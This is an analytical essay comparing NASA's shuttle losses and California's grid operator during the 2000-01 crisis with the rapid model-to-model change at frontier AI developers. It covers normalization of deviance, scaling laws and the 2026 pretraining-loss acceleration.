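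On 4 July 1982, at the end of the fourth flight, President Reagan announced that the shuttle would be "fully operational" from the next one. The board gives two reasons for the announcement, neither of them technical. NASA wanted approval for a space station, which would not move forward while the shuttle counted as developmental, and the shuttle was competing with a European rocket, Ariane, for commercial satellites. Four successful flights were almost no evidence of safety. Even with a loss rate of 53% per flight, there would be about a 5% chance of four successes in a row (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05).

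The board records that Richard Truly, the head of NASA's spaceflight office, later said he did not think the word "operational" had "fooled anybody within the program". But managers still had to keep to a schedule set as if the shuttle were operational. NASA had expected to prepare a returned orbiter, the winged part that carried the crew, for its next flight in 10 working days. By the end of 1985 this was taking 67 days on average. NASA flew nine missions that year anyway and aimed for 24 a year by 1989. Under this pressure, managers increasingly accepted parts that performed below specification, reasoning that earlier flights with the same faults had succeeded.

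### Two losses in 113 flights

*Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight. NASA stopped flying for 32 months and then completed 87 missions without losing a crew. On 1 February 2003 *Columbia* broke up over Texas while returning from the 113th flight.

Two losses in 113 flights is a rate of 1.8%. The board estimates that rockets of all kinds fail between 2% and 5% of the time, so the shuttle was about as dangerous as other rockets, or slightly less. In September 2001 a senior NASA official testified that the agency had cut the shuttle's risk by more than a factor of five. The flight record could not confirm this. By the rule of three, even the full run of 87 successes is compatible with a loss rate of 1 in 29, barely better than the rate of 1 in 25 up to and including *Challenger*.

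### Seals that eroded

NASA's contractor Morton Thiokol built each booster in segments, with rubber O-rings to seal the joints against hot gas. The design allowed for no erosion of the rings. Boin and van Eeten (2013), in *The Resilient Organization*, draw on Vaughan's research to describe how engineers came to accept erosion. Doubts about the seals arose in the mid-1970s. After years of tests, engineers at NASA and Thiokol agreed unanimously that the joint did not behave as designed but was an acceptable risk.

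When gas first eroded a ring in flight, by about a twentieth of an inch, the engineers identified a cause and tested a solution. The next flights had no erosion, so the engineers believed they had solved the problem. When erosion returned, they repeated the same steps.

Each joint had a second O-ring as a backup. According to the board, NASA had put the joint in its most critical category but later moved it to a lower one because of this backup. In the month before the accident, NASA marked the problem as closed in its reporting system.

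In January 1985, a shuttle stood on the launch pad through three exceptionally cold nights. After that flight, engineers found that gas had eroded the first ring and reached the second. They realized they needed data on how cold affected the seals, but getting it was not a priority because the second ring was undamaged and such cold was rare in Florida. A year later, forecasters predicted temperatures for *Challenger*'s launch that were outside anything the engineers had experienced.

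### Foam that came off

The shuttle's external tank held extremely cold propellants, and a layer of foam stopped ice from forming on it. NASA originally required that the tank shed no debris, because parts of the orbiter's heat shielding were so fragile that a thumbnail could mark them. On the first flight, debris damaged the shielding so badly that NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers said afterwards that they would have had a hard time clearing *Columbia* for launch if they had known this would happen. But *Columbia* had landed safely, and NASA kept flying. Over the years, orbiters came back with an average of 143 pits in their tiles.

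Some of the largest pieces of foam came from the bipod ramp, a block shaped by hand near where the orbiter's nose was attached to the tank. The board found in old images that the left ramp had lost foam on six flights before *Columbia*'s last.

| Flight | Foam missing from the ramp area | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| June 1983 | 19 by 12 inches | Repaired the orbiter and closed the matter without correcting the cause |
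| January 1990 | Part of a gap up to 28 inches across | Made small holes in nearby foam to release trapped gas |
| June 1992 | 26 by 10 inches | One office called it an accepted risk, another said it was not a safety issue |
| October 1992 | 8 by 4 inches | Nothing, because nobody noticed until 2003 |
| March 1994 | 1 by 3 inches | Nothing, because nobody noticed until 2003 |
| October 2002 | 4 by 5 by 12 inches | Asked for a study, eventually due after two more flights |

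NASA defined an "accepted risk" as a threat that was understood and considered unlikely to recur. Foam loss from the ramp met neither requirement. Engineers did not know why the foam came off, and it had come off on about one in ten of the flights with images clear enough to tell.

The piece of foam that fell in October 2002 damaged part of a booster. CBS News reported that on 31 October NASA's tank specialists named foam as their only "special topic" of concern before the next launch. Managers approved that launch and did not discuss the October foam loss at the review before *Columbia*'s launch. During *Columbia*'s flight, the manager who chaired the mission team looked up the reasoning for approving the earlier launch and called it "lousy" in an email, according to the board.

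### Normalization of deviance

Before Vaughan studied air traffic controllers, she wrote a book about *Challenger*. She attributed the accident to normalization of deviance, in which people see a departure from the design, suffer no harm from it, and gradually come to treat it as normal.

The process begins with an anomaly that violates a requirement. Engineers analyse it and conclude that the vehicle can tolerate the damage, and the shuttle flies again. Their decision sets a precedent, so they treat the next anomaly of the same kind as already understood. If a later one is somewhat worse, they add it to their experience too. The board compares this experience to an elastic waistband that expands to hold ever larger deviations. It thought it misleading to compare NASA's launches to Russian roulette, as the physicist Richard Feynman had during the *Challenger* inquiry, because someone who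 plays Russian roulette knows that the next shot may kill. NASA's engineers considered one launch at a time, and each decision looked reasonable.

A safe landing after damage shows only that the vehicle survived that amount of damage, in that place and under those conditions. NASA mistakenly treated it as proof of a safety margin.

NASA had a written standard for what was normal, and it forbade both the erosion and the debris. But its requirements were predictions about a vehicle that nobody had flown. NASA's engineers regarded a design as "a hypothesis to be tested", a phrase that Boin and van Eeten take from Vaughan's book. When a flight contradicts such a hypothesis, either the vehicle is dangerous or the requirement was too strict, and on an experimental vehicle the requirement often is too strict. In this case it partly was. According to the findings reproduced by Spaceflight Now, the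 board's tests showed that the panels on the front edge of the wing could withstand much harder impacts than their specification required, although the foam that hit *Columbia* still broke through.

Engineers also expected many anomalies on every mission, so one more was not alarming. Carrier crews could hear a departure from routine over the radio because nearly everything they heard was routine, whereas a NASA engineer looking at foam damage saw one pit among more than a hundred. Companies that build AI models may have the same difficulty noticing a serious anomaly, since their models often surprise them.

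The lack of a settled baseline is only part of the explanation. NASA sometimes grounded the shuttle for months over other anomalies, such as faulty wiring and cracked supports, which the board points out were obviously connected to losing the vehicle. Engineers knew what was happening to the O-rings and the foam but never learned why. Causal knowledge let them tell some dangerous anomalies from harmless ones, even on an experimental vehicle.

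The board's adoption of Vaughan's theory is not independent support for it, because she testified to the board, joined its staff and wrote a chapter of its report, as she recounts in *NASA Revisited*. One important difference between the two histories is that booster engineers had left a trail of increasingly worried documents before *Challenger*, while the board found no such trail about foam. The theory is also easier to apply after an accident. NASA must have accepted many anomalies that never hurt anybody, and nobody has counted them, so it is hard to say how often normalization leads to disaster.

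### The board's benchmark

The board measured NASA against traits from the high-reliability literature and some from Perrow's theory. It wrote that neither theory fitted the accident entirely, but it considered high-reliability theory "extremely useful in describing the culture that should exist" in human spaceflight. It compared NASA with the Navy's reactor and submarine safety programmes, and with the Aerospace Corporation, a research centre that independently checks rockets for the US Air Force before launch.

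NASA's safety oversight was weak. Its safety staff relied on funding from the programmes they were supposed to check, and managers had cut the number of safety staff. NASA tracked 4,222 hazards that could destroy an orbiter and its crew, and had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. Rules required the mission's managers to meet every day during a flight, but the managers had decided this was unnecessary.

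The board recommended an independent engineering authority with its own funding and no responsibility for schedule or cost. Only this authority would grant waivers, and it would decide what counted as an anomaly. The second power directly addressed normalization, since the people under pressure to launch would no longer be able to redefine a problem as routine.

The board's evidence that such independence works on rockets is weak. It reports that launches checked by the Aerospace Corporation failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The rockets may have differed in other ways, and 14.6% is far above the 2–5% that the board gives for almost every rocket. The launches checked by the Aerospace Corporation, which the board held up as a model of reliability, also failed more often than the shuttle, whose failure rate was 1.8%.

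### Boin and Schulman's objection

Boin and Schulman (2008) replied in *Assessing NASA's Safety Culture* that the board had misread and misapplied the research on high-reliability organizations. They concluded that NASA "has never been, nor could it be" such an organization in human spaceflight. They proposed a different framework for what they call reliability-seeking organizations, which pursue reliability without the knowledge or conditions that high-reliability organizations have.

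The board misdescribed the research in at least one place, where it wrote that high-reliability theory considers a system safe if each component is reliable. The Berkeley group had written about training, communication and who makes decisions in an emergency. Leveson's criticism that the theory confuses reliability with safety applies even more strongly to the board's version than to the group's own.

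The Berkeley group's own criteria also support the charge of misapplication. NASA lacked the nearly full technical knowledge that La Porte and Consolini described. The inquiry into *Challenger* found that engineers did not understand the booster joint well, and every shuttle flight was partly a test. The shuttle never flew more than nine times in a year, so NASA's staff had far less practice than air traffic controllers or carrier crews. Nobody could call off an ascent once the boosters were burning, either.

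Even without the two accidents, NASA could not have established a record of high reliability. By the rule of three, 113 flights without a loss would still have been compatible with a loss rate of 1 in 38.

Researchers disagree about how closely NASA resembled a high-reliability organization in other respects. Casler (2014), in *Revisiting NASA as a High Reliability Organization*, finds a resemblance only in how complex and risky its operations are. Boin and van Eeten see a much closer resemblance, crediting NASA with great technical competence, a clear idea of the disasters it had to prevent, elaborate procedures and a culture of care for its astronauts. They are unsure only whether it could still set aside its hierarchy in an emergency, as it had when an explosion crippled Apollo 13. Some of the disagreement is about words. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* (2026), a paper from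 a safety research group at MIT, calls the definition of a high-reliability organization unclear. La Porte himself, in *NASA Cultures* (2006), part of a volume on the agency's history, calls organizational culture a "slippery concept".

If Boin and van Eeten are right, NASA had most of the practices of a high-reliability organization but lacked stable technology, and it lost two crews. That would support the stability condition. If the board is right, NASA lacked the practices too, so its accidents are little help in judging whether the practices would have been enough. The cuts, the old waivers and the missed meetings support the board's view of NASA in 2003. The evidence for 1986 is more mixed. Engineers had tested and argued about the O-rings for years, but the *Challenger* inquiry described a "silent" safety staff who took no part in critical discussions. The shuttle is therefore weaker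 evidence for the stability condition than it first appears.

### What the engineers knew

Boin and Schulman's conclusion that NASA could never have been highly reliable might seem to excuse it for losing two shuttles. Whether the excuse is valid depends on what people at NASA knew, or could easily have found out, before each accident.

On the evening before *Challenger*'s launch, 34 people from NASA and Thiokol discussed the cold by telephone for two and a half hours. Thiokol's engineers recommended a delay and proposed a minimum launch temperature of 53 degrees Fahrenheit. NASA's booster manager replied, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" The engineers' documented evidence was weak. They had no test data on cold O-rings, and one of them realized during the call that there had also been a problem in a warm test firing. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, later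 said he could not quantify his concern but knew the cold was "away from goodness".

Thiokol then reversed its recommendation. Boin and van Eeten write that the engineers voted to launch despite their worries. According to the board, only Thiokol's managers voted, and engineers who still objected testified later that management's authority had intimidated them. The board's account is probably more accurate, since it is more detailed and cites testimony, and it implies that the managers overruled the engineers rather than persuading them.

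*Columbia*'s engineers had more time. According to NASA's *Columbia's Last Mission* (2011), a piece of foam 21 to 27 inches long and 12 to 18 inches wide came off the left bipod ramp about 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. Launch films showed the strike the next day, and engineers at four NASA centres began working on it without waiting for orders.

Engineers estimated the damage with a computer model called Crater. The foam was 400 times larger than the objects Crater was designed for, and the engineers were running it for the first time without supervision from the experienced team in California. Crater's test data came from tiles, but the foam had struck one of the carbon panels on the wing's front edge. NASA had never tested what foam from the ramp would do to such a panel.

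The engineers wanted the Defense Department to photograph the wing in orbit. Managers cancelled the first request because it had not gone through proper channels, and asked the engineers to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for pictures, which they could hardly do without the pictures. The engineers reported that their limited analysis did not show a danger to the flight. A subordinate then gave the senior managers a short spoken summary that left out the uncertainties.

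In both cases, the engineers knew the conditions were outside anything NASA had tested and told their managers so, but they did not know that the crew would die. The managers treated this uncertainty as if it meant there was no danger. The board concluded that NASA had reversed the burden of proof by asking engineers to show that a flight was unsafe when it should have asked for evidence of safety.

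Boin and van Eeten partly defend NASA. During the Apollo programme, NASA had learned that engineers will keep testing forever if managers let them, because nobody can prove that an experimental spacecraft is safe. NASA therefore demanded data behind every objection. This argument is a good reply to the board's rule that operations "must be proved safe", which no rocket could meet. Boin and van Eeten still think NASA's system had a serious gap, because it had no way to deal with the doubts of a respected engineer who lacked data.

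The defence does not work for these two accidents, because the missing knowledge was easy to get. NASA could have chilled some O-rings and tested them at any time in 1985, or waited for a warmer morning to launch. It could have fired a piece of foam at a wing panel, as the board did after the accident. It could have accepted the offer of photographs, which the board thought might have led to a rescue or repair that brought the crew home. Boin and Schulman are right that NASA could not have reached the reliability of air traffic control, but an organization that cannot prevent every accident can still be to blame for particular ones.

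### A standard for experimental technology

An organization that is still learning how its technology fails can't reasonably be expected to achieve a very low loss rate, but it can be held to strict rules for when it reaches the limits of its knowledge. For example, it could record before each flight the range of conditions in which it has tested the vehicle, and run new tests before going outside that range. An engineer who objected would then only have to show that the conditions were new. Thiokol's engineers could have shown this immediately, and *Columbia*'s engineers could have shown it as soon as they had estimated the size of the foam.

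Such a rule would also delay an unknown but large number of flights that would have been safe, and a programme that followed it might fly so rarely that it would learn more slowly. Applying the rule only to parts whose failure would destroy the vehicle would delay fewer flights, but NASA would have to understand the causes of failure well enough to identify those parts. It had correctly listed the booster joint and the heat shielding as critical, so it understood enough in these two cases.

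The organization should also not relax a requirement just because a flight that violated it landed safely. Someone should first have to explain why the violation happened and why a worse one would be tolerable. As the board recommended, the person who judges the explanation should have no stake in the schedule. Naval Reactors separated these roles while its technology was young, so an organization can do the same before its technology matures.

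Finally, it should tell the people who bear the risk how large the risk is. A test pilot may knowingly accept a roughly 2% chance of death. By calling the shuttle operational, NASA and the White House encouraged people to think of it as ordinary transport, and its passengers included two members of Congress and a schoolteacher, Christa McAuliffe, who died on *Challenger*. Engineers can estimate such a risk, but *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* points out that they cannot settle how much risk is acceptable, because that is partly a moral and political question. After *Challenger*, Reagan decided that the shuttle would no longer launch commercial satellites, and the Defense Department moved nearly all its satellites to uncrewed rockets.

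## California's grid operator when its procedures stopped working

NASA kept to its procedures while flying a vehicle that its engineers did not fully understand. By contrast, the operators of California's electricity grid in 2000 and 2001 understood their equipment, but the market that normally arranged their power supply in advance had stopped working. Stable technology and stable conditions usually go together, so it is hard to tell which of them an organization depends on. The California case helps separate them because conditions changed while the technology stayed mostly the same.

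### Balancing the grid

Few systems are more tightly coupled than a power grid. Electricity is hard to store, so power stations have to produce it at almost the same moment that customers use it. *The Economics of Electricity Reliability* points out that demand varies from minute to minute, and supply has to follow. If supply falls too far behind, automatic switches disconnect equipment to protect it. This puts more strain on the remaining equipment, and the failure can spread across the whole grid.

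California's big utilities used to own both the power stations and the lines. In 1996 the state decided that independent companies would generate power and sell it on wholesale markets, while a new body, the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), would run the high-voltage grid. Boin and van Eeten, who studied both CAISO and NASA, describe a control room with about fifteen operators. Most had learned on the job, either running the grid or in similar work such as air traffic control. A much larger staff of analysts, many with PhDs, worked in the surrounding offices.

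The operators have to keep generation equal to load, the industry's word for demand. Companies normally scheduled nearly all of the load months, days or at least hours ahead, which left time to find any line that would be overloaded. A real-time market covered the last percent or so.

During the crisis, about 10,000 megawatts (MW) of a 40,000 MW peak reached the control room unscheduled, because generating companies were holding back capacity to raise prices. At one point, bids in the real-time market stopped almost overnight. Engineers design a grid to survive the loss of any one component, but de Bruijne and van Eeten point out in *Systems that Should Have Failed* that nobody had designed a backup for the market.

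### Improvising in the control room

CAISO moved analysts into the control room to work beside the operators. The analysts adapted their models for planning responses to equipment failures to show immediately what each option would do to the live grid. Operators also illegally contacted generating companies off the record and told them truthfully how bad things were. A collapse would have hurt the neighbouring grids too, so their operators offered power they had been keeping for their own needs. CAISO got most of what it needed at the last minute, at extremely high prices.

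De Bruijne and van Eeten found that private companies accepted shared responsibility for the grid only when disaster was close, and otherwise avoided any commitment beyond their own business.

Operators also experimented on the live grid and gradually redefined what counted as acceptable reliability. Both practices are alarming, because Rochlin's criteria for high reliability rule out learning the main task by trial and error, and NASA had also redefined what was acceptable before it lost two shuttles.

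The operators could describe the risk they were taking far more precisely than NASA's engineers could describe the danger from foam. Operating reserve is spare generation that can take over at once if a power station or line fails. The rules required a reserve of at least 7%, but the operators sometimes ran the grid with 1.5% or less. They knew that at that level, losing the largest single source of power could use up the entire reserve.

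### Did the lights stay on?

When reserves run too low, CAISO orders a rolling blackout. It decides how much load to cut, and the utilities decide which customers lose power and for how long (California Senate Office of Research, *Blackouts in California*). *California Customer Load Reductions during the Electricity Crisis* (Goldman, Eto and Barbose, 2002) explains that operators would rather deliberately cut off a few customers than risk a spreading failure that cuts off many more. CAISO gave this reason for nearly four hours of blackouts in March 2001, which hit hundreds of thousands of homes and businesses (PBS NewsHour, *Blackouts End, But Power Crunch Continues*, 2001). A rolling blackout is both a failure of service and a safety measure, rather like an aborted landing on a carrier.

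De Bruijne and van Eeten count 27 hours of rolling blackouts on eight days. The lost electricity would have supplied every home in the state for no more than an hour. They conclude that outages stayed within the yearly range recorded under the old utilities, though they admit that the data on how reforms like California's affect reliability are inconclusive.

CAISO declares emergencies in three stages as its reserves shrink, and at stage 3 blackouts are imminent or under way. The figures below come from the daily entries in CAISO's *Grid Emergencies History Report* (2024). Customers with interruptible contracts are businesses that agreed to occasional power cuts in return for lower rates.

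| Number of days with | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stage 1 emergency | 4 | 55 | 70 | 2 |
| A stage 2 emergency | 1 | 36 | 65 | 1 |
| A stage 3 emergency | 0 | 1 | 38 | 0 |
| Cuts to customers with interruptible contracts | 1 | 23 | 30 | 2 |
| Cuts to other customers | 0 | 1 | 7 | 0 |

De Bruijne and van Eeten report 125 days of stage 3 emergencies, but that is the two-year total for stage 1. The correct figure for stage 3 is 39 days, which is still remarkable. CAISO was in stage 3 on all 32 days from 16 January to 16 February 2001 and cut off ordinary customers on only three of them.

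The count of eight blackout days leaves out the businesses with interruptible contracts, which lost power on 53 days in two years. At Pacific Gas and Electric, which the Berkeley group had studied, these contracts allowed 100 hours of cuts a year, and nearly all these customers had reached that limit by the end of January 2001. The California Public Utilities Commission reported that blackouts and interruptions together affected about a third of Californians. It calculated that northern California would have avoided 65% of its blackout hours, and southern California all its blackouts, if the five largest independent generators had run all their available capacity that winter and spring.

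The North American Electric Reliability Council predicted 260 to 700 hours of rolling blackouts for the summer of 2001, but there were none, largely because customers used less electricity. Goldman and colleagues report that Californians cut summer peak demand by about 10%, after adjusting for weather and economic growth, and estimate that this avoided between 50 and 160 hours of blackouts. The control room's improvising may deserve much of the credit for how the grid performed in the winter, but probably not in the summer.

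Once conditions settled, the emergencies almost disappeared. CAISO had no stage 3 emergency between 2002 and 2019. But serious failures could still happen in calm conditions. In September 2011, a year without an emergency at any of the three stages, CAISO recorded a "major system disturbance" around San Diego. It was an uncontrolled blackout, which the operators had avoided throughout the crisis.

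### How close was it?

Boin and van Eeten credit the operators with skilful improvisation, but the operators spoke of confusion and luck. A shift manager recalled catching one problem with a voltage change that came at the right moment "by sheer stroke of luck". Overloads on high-voltage lines and violations of reliability standards became more common. Computers failed, and some generators ignored orders.

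California's grid may have avoided collapse largely by luck. It went 38 days in stage 3 without collapsing, but by the rule of three, the risk could still have been as high as 8% a day. At that risk, a grid would more likely than not collapse within nine days. Even the 8% bound is too low, because most of the 38 days were consecutive and so not independent.

CAISO could not have kept this up for long. Its director of grid operations said the crisis had led to burnout and divorce among the operators, and CAISO later faced a court case over excessive overtime.

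De Bruijne and van Eeten consider the objection that this was not reliability, only "operating at the edge of failure, mixed with a dose of luck". They concede that it may be true, but are struck that CAISO did not fail. They suspect that many more such organizations exist, and propose studying those that should have failed but did not. That would repeat the Berkeley group's selection problem, because the sample would leave out organizations that improvised in the same way and failed.

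### Steady results from unsteady inputs

Paul Schulman, who along with Boin argued that NASA could never have been a high-reliability organization, also studied CAISO's control room over several years with Emery Roe. Schulman and Roe's *High Reliability Management* focuses on the skills of the professionals who keep a critical service running under stress.

Their theory concerns variation in what an organization has to work with, in how it does the work, and in the results. Schulman (2021) explains that an ordinary high-reliability organization keeps all three kinds of variation low. It has steady resources and demand and follows elaborate procedures, so its service is steady and safe. CAISO's supply varied wildly from day to day, but its operators kept the results fairly steady by varying how they did the work, finding power from different places and by different means each day. Weick, Sutcliffe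 and Obstfeld had similarly argued that reliable people vary their actions to suit the circumstances.

Schulman, Roe and colleagues (2004), in *High Reliability and the Management of Critical Infrastructures*, go further and argue against Perrow that complexity and tight coupling can help operators. In California, a collapse would also have hit the generators and neighbouring grids, which gave the operators bargaining power. A complex grid also offers more ways to solve a problem. But these advantages help only operators who understand the connections well enough to use them.

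An operator also needs options to vary its work. With spare generators, several routes and willing neighbours, it can replace whatever fails. Once these run out, it can only cut load. Businesses with interruptible contracts had provided one such option, but according to Goldman and colleagues, the load they could give up fell from about 2,400 MW in 2000 to about 800 MW by the summer of 2001. Most of the drop came from businesses leaving the programmes, and the rest from businesses that had reached their yearly limit.

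De Bruijne and van Eeten's second case is in some ways a better test of the stability condition, because the technology changed too. Between 1996 and 2001, the Dutch mobile operator KPN Mobile rapidly expanded and modernized its network, and ended up with seven times as many customers and six times as many services. The share of calls that went through rose steadily, while incidents that affected customers increased by only 50%. This suggests that a company can stay reliable while its technology changes quickly. But a failed call seldom hurts anyone, and a phone network handles so many calls that common faults soon show up. KPN could therefore learn from its failures without doing much harm.

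### What the operators could still rely on

Of the four parts of the stability condition, the crisis mainly removed settled procedures. The grid was also partly unfamiliar, because the reform had joined the utilities' networks and sent more power along new paths. But electricity still behaved as the engineers' models predicted, and instruments showed operators the effect of an action within seconds. Operators also agreed that an uncontrolled collapse of the grid must never happen.

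Boin and van Eeten conclude from comparing CAISO with NASA that people must be able to improvise even when safety procedures are good. This is probably right, but the two organizations differed in more than their willingness to depart from procedure. A grid operator can see at once whether an action has helped and can usually try another, whereas NASA could not repeat a launch or re-entry that had gone wrong. An organization that improvised as CAISO did, but without its knowledge and feedback, might just make more mistakes in less time.

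According to Schulman, reliable organizations use such knowledge by starting from the disaster they must prevent and working backwards to the conditions that could lead to it. These conditions may be physical, such as excessive pressure, or organizational, such as a breakdown of trust between departments. Managers try to keep operations out of these "precursor zones". When people are unsure whether they are in one, they treat the uncertainty as a warning. An air traffic controller who reports being in "unstudied conditions" can close a sector, and a reactor operator can shut down the plant.

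Schulman thinks "unknown unknowns" seldom cause major accidents in such systems. He worries more about "unknown knowns", which are facts that somebody knew or could have worked out but that did not reach the right person in time. This is one reason staff keep asking what they have left out.

By this standard, CAISO was not a high-reliability organization in early 2001, since it spent a month in a precursor zone. Unlike a nuclear plant, it could not shut down, because that would have caused the blackout it existed to prevent. The crisis is therefore better evidence that skilled people can keep a familiar system running through a bad period than that they can make it highly reliable during one.

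Schulman limits the theory to organizations that have long provided the same service with mature, well-understood technology, and explicitly excludes those that develop new technology. People in mature organizations can usually agree on whether an action was an error because they know what it should have achieved. People often forgive a research organization's earlier failures if it eventually succeeds, whereas a single later failure can destroy a high-reliability organization's record.

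His example of a problem outside these limits is the COVID-19 pandemic. Health officials had not agreed on a death toll that must never be reached, and they could predict the effects of few measures. Schulman quotes a physician who thought that doctors' frantic prescribing, especially of the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine, had probably done more harm than good. The doctors improvised under pressure, as the grid operators had, but they could not tell within seconds whether they were making things worse.

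## How much changes from one frontier model to the next

Schulman's theory leaves out organizations that develop new technology, as every frontier developer does. But these companies also run a service every day, and parts of their technology are almost ten years old. They come much closer to meeting some parts of the stability condition than others.

### A new version every two or three months

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many test results into one index of capability and lists the models that set a new record on it. These are OpenAI's entries from April 2025 to March 2026, excluding o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro, which use more computation on each answer but are not new models.

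| Model | Release date | Days since the previous one | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | – | 147 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 113 | 150 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 126 | 155 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 | 156 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 28 | 159 |

The average interval between releases is 81 days, and releases have probably become more frequent since. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, 257 days after GPT-5.4 Pro, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). At least three other models came out in between (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra), so the average gap was at most 64 days. Anthropic releases models at a similar pace. Its Opus 4.6 came two and a half months after Opus 4.5, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

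Naval Reactors introduced a new core design about every two years. A frontier developer at this pace releases nine to eleven versions in that time. Schäbe and Braband cite a recommendation that safety-critical equipment have a million hours of operation and at least two years of experience. A developer could accumulate the hours in six weeks by running a thousand copies of a model continuously, but to get two years of experience it would have to keep a version in service long after releasing several newer ones.

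### What has lasted

Some of the technology has changed little. Frontier models are still transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017, and developers still begin by training them to predict the next word. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many methods of modern AI mostly harness this one "much simpler and less interpretable process".

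Developers have changed a great deal about what they build on top of pretraining. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes two such layers, post-training and a "harness" of surrounding software that lets the model apply its knowledge to a task. Around the end of 2024, developers began to use much more reinforcement learning, to use more computation for each answer, and to have models write out their reasoning before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out that these changes came within the same few months, which makes their effects hard to separate. Models can now also use tools, run code and work with other agents.

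Even the direction of change was hard to predict. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that governments were writing laws on the assumption that bigger pretraining runs were the way to better AI, just as companies were turning to other methods. But in 2026, pretraining began to improve quickly again.

Rickover also kept one basic technology and changed the parts around it, but this comparison is too favourable to AI developers. Naval Reactors kept the way its plants produced and removed heat, which largely determines how a reactor can fail. AI developers keep changing what they reward and which tools they connect to a model, and its harmful behaviour depends heavily on both.

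### What a scaling law predicts

The field's best candidate for causal knowledge is a formula that predicts a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. In Raschka's example, the model reads "I really like" and assigns a probability to "chocolate" coming next. Researchers take the negative natural logarithm of that probability, do the same for every other word, and average the results to get the loss, also called log-perplexity.

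A scaling law relates loss to the size of the model and the amount of training text. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this one:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights in the network and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. For the paper's data, E was 1.69, A was 406, B was 411, α was 0.34 and β was 0.28.

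The formula helps a company decide how to spend its money. It predicts a loss of about 1.99 for a model with 280 billion weights trained on 300 billion tokens of text. For roughly the same amount of computing, it predicts about 1.94 for a model a quarter of that size trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind had already trained the larger model when it trained the smaller one, which did better.

Engineers fit a scaling curve to a series of small models and extrapolate it to a large one. According to *Scaling Laws*, a textbook chapter, they trust the curve enough to commit a year of computing time based on it. NASA had no comparable predictive knowledge about the space shuttle's foam.

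But the curve comes from fitting data, and no accepted theory explains the values of its constants. An earlier version from 2020 led developers to make models too large and train them on too little text. The mistake went uncorrected until 2022. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that it mattered little until training runs became huge, and that the experiments needed to expose it were expensive. The method relies on small experiments, so it is a serious weakness that an error can be harmless in them and costly at full scale.

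### The acceleration of 2026

In November 2026 Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models, figures that companies usually keep secret. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed them for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which OpenAI had kept out of their training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

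overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. In more familiar terms, the typical probability that the model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

Under a scaling law, progress would normally slow. With Hoffmann's constants, ten times as much computing removes about 30% of the loss that training can still remove, and the next tenfold increase removes 30% of a smaller amount. OpenAI may have found better training methods, which would change the constants, or it may have been catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once.

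Anthropic's data slightly favour the second explanation. Anthropic published its loss curve on 4 December, and according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR found that it had also steepened in 2026, but less clearly. The change was less clear partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. A discovery that transformed pretraining everywhere would probably have bent both curves more sharply.

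The size of the acceleration is also uncertain. Techkoll reports that METR now puts it at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the sample of code was small, and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o. That change may distort the slow early trend, but it cannot explain a sudden drop two years later.

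OpenAI's engineers may have seen the drop coming, since they could extrapolate from their own small runs, but people outside the company apparently did not. Either way, even the most predictable quantity in frontier AI changed pace within a few months.

### From loss to abilities

A safety team needs to know what a model can do, and loss is a rough guide to that. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not measure because it happens after pretraining. Conversely, Techkoll reports that neither Epoch's index nor METR's own shows an acceleration to match the one in OpenAI's loss.

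In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much capability improves when loss stays the same. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as capability at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' models. If it does, about half of their progress would not show up in the loss.

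Researchers have argued for years about whether new abilities appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Wei and colleagues collected many cases, such as arithmetic, in which scores stayed near chance as models grew and then climbed steeply.

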